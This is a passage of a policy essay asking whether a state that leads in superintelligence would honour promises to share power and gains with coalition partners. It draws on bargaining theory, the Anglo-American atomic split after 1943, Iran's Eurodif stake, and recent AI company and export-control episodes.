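MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, see an opportunity for a deal before anyone knows who will come out ahead. They imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each side should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

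A guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything are the same on average, so preferring the guarantee depends on the first fifth being worth more than the later ones. For wealth this is quite plausible. Suppose the value of a share grows with its square root, so a share four times as large is worth only twice as much. A 20% chance of everything is then worth the same as a guaranteed 4%, which makes a guaranteed 20% much better.

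Under the same assumption, a state has less reason to share as its chance of winning rises. A state with an 80% chance of winning would give up as much as 36% of the total to be sure of the rest. At 95% it would give up about 10%, at 99% about 2%, and once it had won, nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect the winner to have no incentive to share power. They call making such commitments credible "very challenging", though they think AI could help.

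Signing early therefore solves only part of the problem. Both sides have a reason to sign before they know who will win, but the winner decides whether to share after it knows. By then, the other members' only leverage is what they can withhold, unless they used the early period to obtain something the winner cannot take back. A guaranteed share of power is also harder to make sense of than a guaranteed share of money. If the state with 80% of the power can seize the other 20%, the guarantee is worth very little.

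The argument applies better to rivals than to allies. The Netherlands has little chance of reaching superintelligence first, so it cannot offer the United States much insurance against losing. But it is uncertain how long the United States will need Dutch machines. An American government worried about its supply might offer a lot for a long-term commitment today, and much less once it had a substitute at home. For allies, the main reason to agree early is to settle terms before it becomes clear how long that need will last.

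Not knowing who will win can also make restraint harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In the model, the temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. This is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose states choose between a gamble and a binding guarantee. The states in the preprint have no such guarantee, so each can only hope that the other holds back. A close race therefore gives both sides good reason to want a binding agreement, but it also strongly tempts them to cheat on a weak one.

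### A sudden lead or a gradual one

The speed of the change matters at least as much as its size. Powell reports a result of Fearon's about two states that bargain over territory, where each gain makes one of them a little stronger. As long as small gains bring only small changes in strength, the two never fight. Each time, the stronger state demands exactly as much as the weaker one will concede without a war. The result changes if a single step brings a large jump in strength. In Powell's version, fighting destroys part of what is at stake. If war would destroy a fifth of the total and both sides are patient, a single step would have to raise the stronger side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

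A coalition with a slowly growing leader would probably go the same way. Suppose the loss that members can impose on the leader falls from 60 to 50, then 40, then 30. Only future losses deter the leader, so the payment the members can sustain falls from 45 to 36 to 27. The leader never has to break the treaty, because it can ask for a modest revision every year and get it. The members lose out, but they can see this happening and withhold their next contribution.

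If the other members' leverage drops from 60 to nothing in a single period, they may find out only after contributing on the old terms. So a gradual lead makes an open breach less likely and limits what members lose by trusting the leader, but it does little to preserve the share they originally agreed on.

### A temporary or uncertain lead

A permanent lead is the hardest case, because the other members may never get a chance to retaliate. Fearon describes a similar difficulty when he explains why states may strike first if surprise gives them a large advantage. In his example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot protect them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim would be dead. The example is too extreme for most coalitions, since an ally that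 loses its share of the profits still survives. It fits better if the leader can permanently shut down the ally's own AI programme. Patell and Guest raise a related worry that a state with a decisive lead may no longer depend on others, and that penalties that look large today may look trivial after AI has multiplied its income.

If the lead is temporary, the members can retaliate once it ends. Suppose each period is a year, and the members can do nothing during the lead but can make the leader lose 60 a year afterward. If those losses begin three years after a breach, the members can enforce a payment of up to about 44, so the leader pays the 40 it owes. If the losses begin after four years, the limit falls to just over 39 and the leader stops paying. Slow detection has the same effect, since members who take four years to notice a breach can't punish it sooner. The members would also have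 to stay angry long enough to carry out the threat.

The promise can also survive some uncertainty about whether a decisive lead will ever come. Suppose the members have a 20% chance each year of permanently losing their leverage. Until then, they can secure about 43, and the leader pays. If the yearly chance is above about 26%, the promise fails at once, because the leader is too likely to escape punishment. Even at 20%, the members should expect only about five years of payments and decide how much to contribute on that basis.

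Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might not need to convince its adversaries completely, since a little more confidence could be enough to keep them from starting a war. Coalition members, however, decide how much to invest. If they think the leader is equally likely to pay forever or not at all, a promise that would be worth 360 if kept is worth 180 to them, and they will invest no more than that. These sums exclude anything the leader might gain from sharing, such as richer customers or loyal allies. A leader that valued those things would pay more than its partners could force it to.

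## Would a dominant member have its own reasons to keep sharing?

If the leader kept sharing for its own reasons, the other members would be relying on its motives, and some motives are more likely than others to last once it has a decisive lead.

### A share the leader would hardly miss

Suppose AI raises American national income tenfold, from about $30 trillion a year to $300 trillion. Sharing 1 percent of that, or $3 trillion, could give about $7,000 a year to each of the roughly 420 million people in the other eight founding members of MacAskill's draft treaty. Americans would keep $297 trillion. A government with even a mild preference for prosperous allies might pay the $3 trillion without any pressure.

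In its newsletter, Forethought makes a similar argument about sovereignty. It asks whether a United States that produced, say, 99% of the world's output would agree to build a superintelligence that refuses to help it crush countries such as Britain or Japan. On the optimistic view, this "isn't a big sacrifice", because the United States could still grow as rich as it liked and protect itself, and ruling other countries is not an important goal for it. In return, other countries would trade with it, leave its data centres alone and stop threatening nuclear war.

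Some of those benefits depend on the other countries staying strong, because a country that can no longer damage data centres can't bargain by offering to spare them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes giving major benefits to countries outside the project so that they don't attack it or steal its models. This gives the project a selfish reason to share, but only while those countries remain a threat. Leaving Japan alone is also cheaper than sending it money every year.

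A fixed sum becomes easier for the leader to afford as it gets richer, but a promised percentage grows with its income. The 48% that MacAskill's split leaves to the other shareholders is $48 billion on a profit of $100 billion, but $4.8 trillion on a profit of $10 trillion. The United States could pay its partners only a tenth of the $4.8 trillion and still make them much richer. Members therefore have some reason to expect generosity, but much less reason to expect the share they were promised. Even generosity that a country can easily afford is not guaranteed. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most have never done so.

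Other goods stay scarce however rich everyone becomes, such as the prized historical artefacts that Patell and Guest mention, or land in a particular place. Military superiority is scarce by definition. If the United States gave every ally missile defences as good as its own, the allies would be safer, but it would lose its advantage over each of them. Political control is similar, since a Canadian vote on how to use a model could go against Washington. Forethought speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to raise an army quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or seize the resources of space and keep everyone else out. Wealth would not make a leader more willing to share powers like these. For example, the leader might sell metal from asteroids cheaply but still insist on deciding who may launch a rocket.

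Cheap gifts can also become a means of pressure. A payment of $7,000 is roughly a tenth of the Netherlands' current output per person. If the Dutch came to rely on it, losing it would hurt them far more than paying it hurts the United States. Washington could then threaten to stop the payments whenever it wanted a military base or wanted the Dutch to stop selling chipmaking machines to someone else. This leverage might give the leader a good reason to keep paying, but it would make the other members less independent.

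### Reputation and legitimacy

Intelsat is an example of a country choosing to share without being forced to. According to Forethought, the United States committed itself to an international satellite system without consulting its partners or facing serious pressure from them. It could have gone ahead alone. The American company COMSAT raised $200 million in a share offering that attracted more money than the company needed, and it had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreement existed. A large part of the US motive was to win friends in the Cold War, particularly in developing countries.

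This motive depended on having a rival. Rich countries later stopped supporting Intelsat as an intergovernmental body, partly because the Cold War had ended and partly because newer systems were competing with it. While the United States competes with China for friends, it has a similar reason to treat its allies well. If it gained a decisive lead, it would no longer need to win that competition.

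A government seen breaking a promise also loses standing at home and abroad, which political scientists call audience costs. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) that concluded these costs can make assurances credible. But other countries can impose them only in later dealings, so Patell and Guest think the international costs could become negligible for a state with a decisive lead. They don't expect audience costs to disappear entirely, because a country might regret becoming a tyrant when it could have been admired, but they doubt this regret would be enough on its own.

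The leader would gain less by withholding its allies' dividend than by dominating adversaries, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it. Damage to the leader's reputation, like any other loss that members can impose, would hold it to modest promises more reliably than to ambitious ones.

Legitimacy might matter even without a rival, because a state whose power others accept needs fewer soldiers and informers to govern. AI could weaken this reason too. If machines did most of the policing and surveillance, ruling by force would be easier, and the leader would seek consent mainly if it valued consent for its own sake.

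### Would the leader bind itself to institutions?

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studied states that had just won a great war and received a "windfall" of power. Such a state can dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. To reassure them, the winner accepts rules that limit what it can do, and in return they commit to an order that favours it. The winner gives up some gains now so that the order lasts.

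Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951, when it was stronger than any previous victor, it led the founding of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods institutions for the world economy and several alliances in Asia. He compares such an order to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept the result because it knows the winner cannot use one term in office to shut it out forever. Coalition members would want the same assurance that whoever leads in AI cannot use that lead to shut them out.

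Ikenberry expects these bonds to hold best between democracies, because their open politics let foreigners see what a government is planning and argue against it. He also expects them to hold best when power is most unequal, because the strong state can then more easily give up short-term gains and the weak states most need protection. An American-led AI coalition would meet both conditions. But he draws on only three main cases, and only the post-1945 settlement clearly succeeded. In 1815, undemocratic governments could not bind themselves convincingly. In 1919, a bargain was possible but failed, partly because of Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness. Ikenberry acknowledges that even after 1945, the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible.

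*Institutionalized Disagreement* is a debate between Jervis, Nau and Schweller about Ikenberry's book. In it, Nau quotes Ikenberry's explanation that the leading state restrains itself because it is "sitting on a declining power base". Institutions let that state keep its advantages after it has weakened. A country that expected its AI lead to fade would have this reason to accept rules, but one that expected its lead to last forever would not. Ikenberry's theory therefore works well for a large temporary lead, but not for a decisive one.

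Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions effectively limit a dominant state. In the lines that Nau quotes, he argues that an institution is either a tool of strong states that can bind only weak ones, or independent of strong states but too weak to bind them. An AI organisation that ran on American money and data centres would be the first kind, and one with an office in Geneva but no computing power of its own would be the second.

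The two scholars also explain the same history differently. After the Soviet Union collapsed, no country could match the United States, yet its allies neither left NATO nor armed themselves against it. Ikenberry credits the institutions with reassuring them. Schweller thinks the allies simply trusted that the United States meant them no harm, and that the institutions lasted because relations were already peaceful. Both accounts predict what happened in the 1990s, so we cannot use that decade to choose between them. Glaser (2019) raises another objection, that the idea of a liberal international order concentrates on its members and neglects the states outside it. This is a serious gap for the question of continued sharing, since fear of an outside enemy may be what keeps a leader considerate towards its friends.

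In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) revisited his argument in light of events such as the Iraq War. That war is awkward for the argument because the United States invaded over the objections of France and Germany, both NATO allies. NATO survived but did not stop the invasion.

Jervis agrees with Schweller that institutions will not restrain a major power when it makes a decision, and adds that the United States is strong and insular enough to resist much of their influence. But he argues that institutions can change beforehand what a government wants and what tools it has. In his example, Germany has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Similarly, an American government that had built its best models only inside a joint project might have no national laboratory to fall back on. The German example is only partly encouraging,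 because Germany was a protected ally rather than the leader, and habits of this kind took decades to form, while a lead in AI might arrive within a few years.

### Companies, voters, Congress and the courts

AI companies in the leading country may also defend the interests of foreign partners. Forethought points out that these companies want foreign customers because a bigger market means more sales and higher prices. Data centres abroad would also give them more bargaining power with their own government. According to Forethought, the US government threatened to destroy the AI company Anthropic when it insisted that nobody use its systems for legal mass surveillance. Such a threat gives companies a reason to want allies overseas, but it also shows how much pressure a government can put on them.

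The companies want to sell their services, so they would lobby for paid access rather than dividends to foreign governments. Their interest in foreign customers could also shrink. If the United States really produced 99% of the world's output, foreigners could hardly account for more than a small fraction of sales. And under MacAskill's draft, the companies would be contractors and would not own the models, so they would have less reason to care who the customers were.

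Voters are a weaker safeguard. Patell and Guest find it unclear whether Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Voters might be more likely to object if the promise had been made to Canada or Britain. Still, it would not be hard for a candidate to argue for spending $48 billion at home instead of sending it abroad.

Congress can stop a payment more easily than it can force one, as its treatment of ITER showed. It also might not know about some of the things a leader could share, in which case it could not insist on sharing them. Patell and Guest describe the special access programmes that protect the most sensitive military technology. For some of these programmes, the defence secretary may limit information to a few senior members and staff on the defence and intelligence committees. Congress also does not reliably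 restrain a president who uses force. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without getting its approval first.

Courts would help most if the promise took the form of ordinary property. A Japanese fund that owned shares in an American company could sue if the company declared a dividend and then withheld it. A treaty is less secure, because in American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security. So a legislature that wanted to stop sharing could usually change the law first.

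### When leaders or their aims change

Even if Schweller is right that allies trusted American intentions, they also need those intentions to last. Game theorists call a state's hidden motives its *type*, and their standard models assume that a state's type never changes. In practice, officials change and so do their aims. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*. A decisive lead would make the problem worse, because no official has ever held that much power, so nobody can judge from experience how one would behave.

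They work the problem into a simple model. A rival must choose between starting a war now, at a cost of c, and trusting a United States that is restrained at present. If the United States later turns aggressive, the rival loses a larger amount, V. With p as the chance of that change, the rival holds back only if

p ≤ c / V

If war would cost the rival 20 and subjugation 100, it would tolerate at most a 20% chance that American aims will change.

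Allies deciding whether to contribute face a milder version of this problem, because ordinary changes of government make the leader's promise less valuable but not worthless. Suppose again that the leader promises 40 a year in return for a contribution of 200, and that the promise is worth 360 today if the leader keeps it forever. If the current president is certain to pay for the next four years, and each later four-year term brings a 20% chance that the payments stop for good, the promise is worth about 261. The allies should therefore still contribute, and should refuse only if the chance exceeds about 42% per term.

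But assuming a constant chance is probably too optimistic. The risk may rise as a decisive lead gets closer, because there is more to gain from breaking the promise and because the presidency may attract different candidates once it carries that much power. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and continuing to talk, so that each government renews the assurances. They think neither measure is enough by itself.

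One president may stop the payments and the next may restart them, as Bush did when he brought the United States back into ITER. But if the leader had dismantled an ally's own AI programme, the ally could not recover so easily.

### What a leader would probably share

The leader's own motives favour some gains much more than others.

| What members want | What sharing costs the leader | Would it probably share willingly? |
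|---|---|---|
| Medicines and civilian science | Some lost sales | Yes |
| Paid access to models | Little, since customers pay | Yes, though perhaps not to the newest models |
| Fixed payments | A small part of a much larger income | Probably, but a later government could stop |
| A large percentage of profit | More as profits rise | Doubtful |
| Advanced weapons | Part of its military superiority | No, except perhaps defences that it still controls |
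| Model weights or binding votes | Sole control of the AI | No |

Medical advances are the easiest gains for a dominant member to keep sharing. Patell and Guest name the eradication of disease as a goal that the United States shares even with its adversaries. Once a drug's formula is public, the leader cannot take it back. The leader would be more reluctant to share the system that discovered the drug, because it might also help someone design a pathogen.

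Paid access alone could be valuable to other countries. Forethought argues that AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value they create. If several companies sold similar models and competed on price, foreign customers could gain a great deal without any ownership stake.

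A joint project might remove that competition. Under MacAskill's limit on outside training, the project could become the only seller of the best models and charge more for them. Members would get part of the higher price back as profit, but only if the leader kept its promise. Otherwise, they could end up worse off than ordinary customers in a competitive market.

Control of the models is the hardest thing for other members to get through a leader's goodwill. Forethought says that, by default, the board of the first project to build AGI would have the final say over how its systems behave and over any systems they help build. The project could later give away some of that power, for example by handing the weights to other governments, but nothing would oblige it to.

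## What happened when the shared technology was a strategic one?

The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat while its partners still needed its rockets, but communications satellites, unlike nuclear technology, never let it threaten anyone. In 1943 Britain joined the American project to build the atomic bomb, and three years later an American law cut Britain off from the results. In the 1970s Iran lent France money for a plant to enrich uranium for nuclear fuel, but never received any of the fuel. These cases stand out because the sharing broke down, so they can show how such a promise fails but not how often. Neither case involved a decisive lead, since the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years and France never had a monopoly on enrichment.

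### Britain's shrinking contribution

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in research on an atomic bomb. Physicists working there had calculated that a few kilograms of uranium could destroy a city, and their findings led the United States to take the idea seriously. That October, President Roosevelt proposed coordinating the two efforts. The British exchanged information but kept their programme separate, partly because they doubted American security.

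Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was losing its value and that it would soon have almost nothing to bring to a merger. That December, Roosevelt agreed to limit what Britain received to information it could use during the war, despite an earlier understanding that scientific exchange would be unrestricted. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, reasoned that the United States was doing nine tenths of the work and might as well share as little as it could.

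Britain retaliated by keeping its scientists at home, which slowed some of the American work, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. Officials in London looked into building a bomb alone, but estimated that it would take up to five years and perhaps 20,000 workers, and would probably come too late for the war in Europe. This left Britain with a poor alternative to cooperation and only a little leverage. That leverage was enough, because by March 1943 Roosevelt's science advisers had decided that a few British specialists were worth having.

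### The promises at Quebec and Hyde Park

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The United States and Britain promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

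The fourth clause let the President decide the terms on which Britain would share in any industrial or commercial benefits after the war, because the United States was bearing most of the cost. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the President considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". A British company hoping to sell reactors in 1950 could have relied only on a future president's sense of fairness. Churchill accepted this because he cared much more about Britain having its own bomb after the war than about selling electricity.

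The agreement allowed more sharing of information, but only for a limited purpose. Scientists in the same field would exchange everything. Britain would need to know how to design and run large plants to build its own, but the committee would approve exchanges of that knowledge case by case, if they helped finish the project sooner. Neither leader wrote down what would happen once the bomb existed.

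They filled this gap a year later at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Their note of the conversation provided for full collaboration on military and commercial uses, which "should continue after the defeat of Japan unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was the strongest promise Britain ever received, but it was also the least official, a secret record initialled by the two men. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, says an Air Ministry unit photographed the document and a trusted officer flew it out.

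### How the United States cut Britain off

In November 1945 President Truman signed a short memorandum with Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, and Mackenzie King of Canada. It called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy, and the three leaders asked the wartime committee to work out the details. The talks began well for Britain. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the new secretary of war, Robert Patterson, told the members that a new agreement would replace the old one completely, including the clause on industrial benefits. Arneson's State Department history of the dispute, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, adds that the negotiators planned letters confirming that Britain could develop atomic energy commercially without restriction.

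Then the American members drew back. The United Nations Charter would have required them to register a new agreement, which might have made it public just as the UN was starting talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans did not want to help build them in a country so exposed to attack. By 15 April 1946 the committee was deadlocked.

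Attlee wrote to Truman the next day that full cooperation could hardly mean less than a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. Truman replied that the phrase was "very general" and that nobody had told him it would oblige the United States to help build a British plant. He said he would not have signed if they had. He printed this reply in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs.

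In June Attlee tried again, writing that Britain had left the large plants to the United States and concentrated on radar and jet engines, confident that it would later have access to what the Americans learned. This account slightly flattered Britain, since the British had themselves held back from a joint project in 1941. He was harder to answer when he pointed out that the Americans were still willing to cooperate in buying uranium, which benefited them, but not in sharing information, which would benefit Britain.

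Truman did not reply to this before Congress acted. On 1 August he signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act. The Act, which made no exception for allies, banned any exchange with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from giving nuclear material to any foreign government. Anyone who passed on secret data to give a foreign nation an advantage could go to prison for up to twenty years.

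International agreements could override the Act only if the government made them after it became law and either the Senate approved them as treaties or Congress approved them. This excluded the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. When the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained in June 1947 that the United States had not kept to them, the American ambassador answered that the law restricted what his government could do. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* reports this reply but does not mention that Truman had signed the law after hearing Britain's objections.

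### Broken, unclear or forgotten?

Whether the United States broke its word depends on which document one reads.

| Promise | What it committed the United States to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, on using the bomb | Ask for Britain's consent first | Britain consented in July 1945; the two governments ended the rule in 1948 |
| Quebec, on industrial benefits | Whatever the President thought fair | The clause lapsed in 1948 |
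| Quebec, on information | Exchange that would help to finish the wartime project | Largely kept, after delays, until the war ended |
| Hyde Park | Full collaboration until both sides agreed to stop | Broken by 1946 |
| Washington, 1945 | "Full and effective cooperation" | The two sides never agreed what it meant |

The clearest breach was of the Hyde Park agreement. The United States ended the collaboration without Britain's consent, which the agreement required. American officials could not claim for long that they didn't know about the agreement, since Stimson had asked for the photograph of it a year before the Act. But it was a secret note initialed by two leaders, so Britain could not take it to a court or to Congress. Truman's account of his quarrel with Attlee does not mention the agreement.

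The 1945 memorandum was more unclear than broken. Truman read it narrowly, as covering only basic science, but the text did not rule that out. Canada, which had also signed it, declined to take sides. Attlee urged Mackenzie King to take a strong position, but the Canadian embassy wrote back only that Canada had always given the Americans full information about its own work. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, thought this letter was a way to avoid interpreting the memorandum at all. A small member of an AI coalition might be just as reluctant to contradict the leader's reading of an agreement.

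The change of leaders mattered because Roosevelt and Churchill had treated the arrangement as a personal understanding, and by August 1945 neither was in office. But Roosevelt himself had restricted the exchange in 1942, when he thought he could do without British help, so he might not have kept the promise even if he had lived.

Secrecy also did damage. Roosevelt had not told Congress about the Quebec agreement, and Britain's own ministers may not have known much more. Hansard (1954) records Herbert Morrison, a member of the wartime government, saying that the War Cabinet had not heard of the agreement, while Churchill thought his telegram about it might have gone astray. Churchill finally showed the text to McMahon in January 1952, according to Hansard (1954). The University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954* explains that Churchill believed the Act had passed because Washington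 did not know how closely the two countries had worked together. This may well be true of Congress, but it can't be true of Truman, who had Attlee's long cable.

The underlying cause was that the United States no longer needed what Britain had contributed, because by the summer of 1945 it had the plants, the designs and a working bomb. Truman said he wanted to protect the UN talks and keep reactors out of range of an enemy. He may have been sincere, but he could act on those reasons because the United States had so little to lose by refusing Britain. As the economic models predict, a commitment problem can arise even when the leader is honest. An AI coalition could remove some of the other causes by publishing its treaty, defining its terms and getting Congress to approve it, but those steps would not make the leader need its partners again.

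### What uranium bought

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. In July 1946 the two countries had agreed to split new ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo, equally. Britain had no plants running that could use its half, so the ore piled up while the American bomb programme ran short. By late 1947 Britain had about 3,200 tons.

This gave Britain real leverage, but it got surprisingly little for it. The January 1948 arrangement gave the United States all the Congo's production for two years, a further 250 tons already on its way to Britain, and most of the British stockpile. Britain also lost its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return, it got cooperation in nine areas of information, as far as American law allowed. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a committee of Congress that the exchange seemed "heavily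 loaded in our favor", because the Americans stood to learn more than they shared.

The British had started with instructions not to ship any of the uranium stockpile, and went home halfway through the talks for new ones. One reason they gave way was the Soviet threat. Robert Lovett's negotiators told them that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production suffered. Britain relied on those bombs too, so withholding the uranium would have hurt Britain as well as the United States, and threatening to do so wasn't very convincing.

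Another reason was Britain's dependence on American money. Congress was about to vote on the Marshall Plan of aid to rebuild Europe, and many members wanted to attach conditions about uranium. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) show Lovett arguing against these conditions, partly because no British government could be seen to sell such an asset for dollars. But he warned that Congress might impose them if the talks failed. American officials also agreed not to offer information in exchange for ore, which made it harder for Britain to use its strength in ore to get the information it lacked.

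By then, Britain was asking for fairly little. According to a State Department record of the talks, its representative proposed a list of twelve or fourteen practical obstacles and asked how the Americans had overcome them. Each might delay a British or Canadian project by six months or more, but none would stop the work. The Americans could have met the request without handing over the bomb, yet Arneson conceded that they remained more restrictive in practice than Britain wanted.

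Britain benefited somewhat from the bargain. It kept enough ore for its own reactors, and joint buying later increased supplies for both countries. But Lovett said openly that the Americans expected to need the arrangement only until new techniques reduced their dependence on imported uranium. Allies that supply chipmaking equipment should expect a leader to plan in the same way. They would also be worse off if they let the leader negotiate chips and model access separately.

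### Why cooperation came back in 1958

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb without American help, partly because of the American cutoff. In October 1949, seven weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a minister told Parliament that cooperation with the United States and Canada was "not regulated by formal agreements" (Hansard, 1949). The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) loosened the ban slightly by allowing some secret data to go to other nations under restrictions. Britain hoped that testing its own bomb in October 1952 would restore the partnership, but it didn't. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen device, which put Britain several years behind again.

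Britain tested a working hydrogen bomb in November 1957. On 3 July 1958, Britain and the United States signed a mutual defence agreement that let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and weapons information. It took effect in August, twelve years after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act.

Britain may have regained American cooperation partly because it no longer needed it. A country gives up less by sharing a secret once the other side has found most of it, and Britain's scientists now had results of their own to trade. The U.S. Congress' *United States Code · Title 42* still reflects this kind of bargain, allowing the president to share certain military nuclear data with a country that makes "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. Britain's contributions before 1945 had not secured the exchange, but what it could contribute in 1958 probably helped a great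 deal.

The timing does not prove it, however. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a month before the British test, which frightened Washington and made pooling Western science much more attractive. President Eisenhower was also keener on allied cooperation than Congress had been in 1946, and both governments wanted to repair relations after falling out over Suez. Since these events happened within two years, nobody can say how much a British hydrogen bomb would have achieved by itself.

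Whatever its cause, the restoration is evidence in the leader's favour. The agreement is still in force, and it gave Britain far more military help than the narrow American reading of 1946 allowed. The United States also never used the bomb to coerce Britain during its four-year monopoly. The British experience supports the fear of losing one's share, but not the fear of being dominated.

An AI coalition could not count on the same recovery. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, and the Cold War gave Washington a lasting reason to want strong allies. Britain also had time to catch up, because a bomb can't be used to design a better one. If a leader's AI did speed up its own development, a partner shut out for twelve years might rebuild what it had lost and find the leader several generations ahead.

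### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Unlike Britain in the Manhattan Project, Iran held shares in Eurodif, a company that several European countries founded in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in southern France. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope that reactors can use. Sweden pulled out in 1974, and Iran, then under the Shah, took over its 10% stake the following year.

Iran held its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a joint firm it set up with a French state company. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, giving Iran an indirect stake of 10%. Iran also lent $1 billion towards building the plant, then another $180 million, and was entitled to buy a tenth of the output. On paper, Iran had a share in a strategic technology in proportion to its contribution, backed by a loan contract and a shareholding.

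After a revolution overthrew the Shah in 1979, Iran's new government had little interest in his plans for nuclear power, so it cancelled contracts and stopped making payments. Eurodif claimed damages, and French courts let it freeze the loan repayments that France owed Iran. When Iran later wanted its uranium, France refused to deliver any. The two governments argued about this for a decade, while armed groups close to Iran held French hostages in Lebanon. France began repaying the loan in 1986, and the two governments reached a final settlement in 1991. In total, France paid an estimated $1.6 billion. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but received no enriched uranium.

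A change of government led Iran, the weaker member, to walk away first, so the case is less clear than one of a leader cheating its partner. France could also argue that it no longer faced the friendly state it had signed with. Even so, the parts of Iran's claim had very different outcomes. Iran eventually recovered money, but probably less than it had lent in real terms, because prices in the United States had risen about two and a half times since 1975. It kept its shares on paper. The enriched uranium, which could have had military value after further enrichment, was the one thing France would not hand over, and Iran could not force it to because the plant stood on French soil.

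Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Their sincerity is disputed, since Iran had other motives for wanting its own plants. But a member that loses access to a shared facility has at least a plausible excuse to build its own, as Britain did in 1947. The leader may then face the spread of technology that its restrictions were meant to prevent.

### What AI companies and export rules have shown so far

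No group of governments has yet promised to divide the gains from advanced AI, so none has broken such a promise. The nearest recent examples concern companies' promises about their own conduct and one American export order, and they are much weaker evidence than the nuclear cases.

OpenAI made the promise that most resembles gain-sharing. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns beyond investors' caps would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent, whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps and gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rose enough.

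Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff take $300 billion in total. If the company paid out that much, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old terms and would receive $78 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received $700 billion under the old terms and would receive $260 billion under the new ones, leaving aside the right to extra shares. The new terms are better for the non-profit if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse if it does extremely well, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

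OpenAI renegotiated the terms with the agreement of its non-profit's board, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the plan proceed after winning changes to it. OpenAI wanted more capital and investors disliked the caps, so it was not abandoning partners it no longer needed. But people outside the company, whom the old terms were supposed to benefit, took no part in the negotiations. Citizens of a small coalition member might have a government to negotiate for them, which would be an improvement, but perhaps not a large one.

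In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge concerned safety, not sharing gains, and Anthropic dropped it because it worried about falling behind, whereas coalition members fear that a leader will break its promise once it is far ahead. Still, the case complicates the hope that a rival keeps a leader considerate. Competition with China would give the United States a reason to keep its allies strong, but also a reason to drop any commitment that slowed it down.

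The third example involves a government. Forethought cites the handling of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as evidence that allied access to the most advanced models is under threat. In June 2026, an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

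Washington could thus change the terms of allied governments' access without asking them. According to Brookings, the order applied to foreign nationals in general, which would include British officials as well as Russian ones. It broke no treaty, because none gave the allies a right to the models, and the restriction was temporary. It also affected American users, which may have made it harder to keep in place. If companies could reliably verify nationality, a future order could shut out only foreigners.

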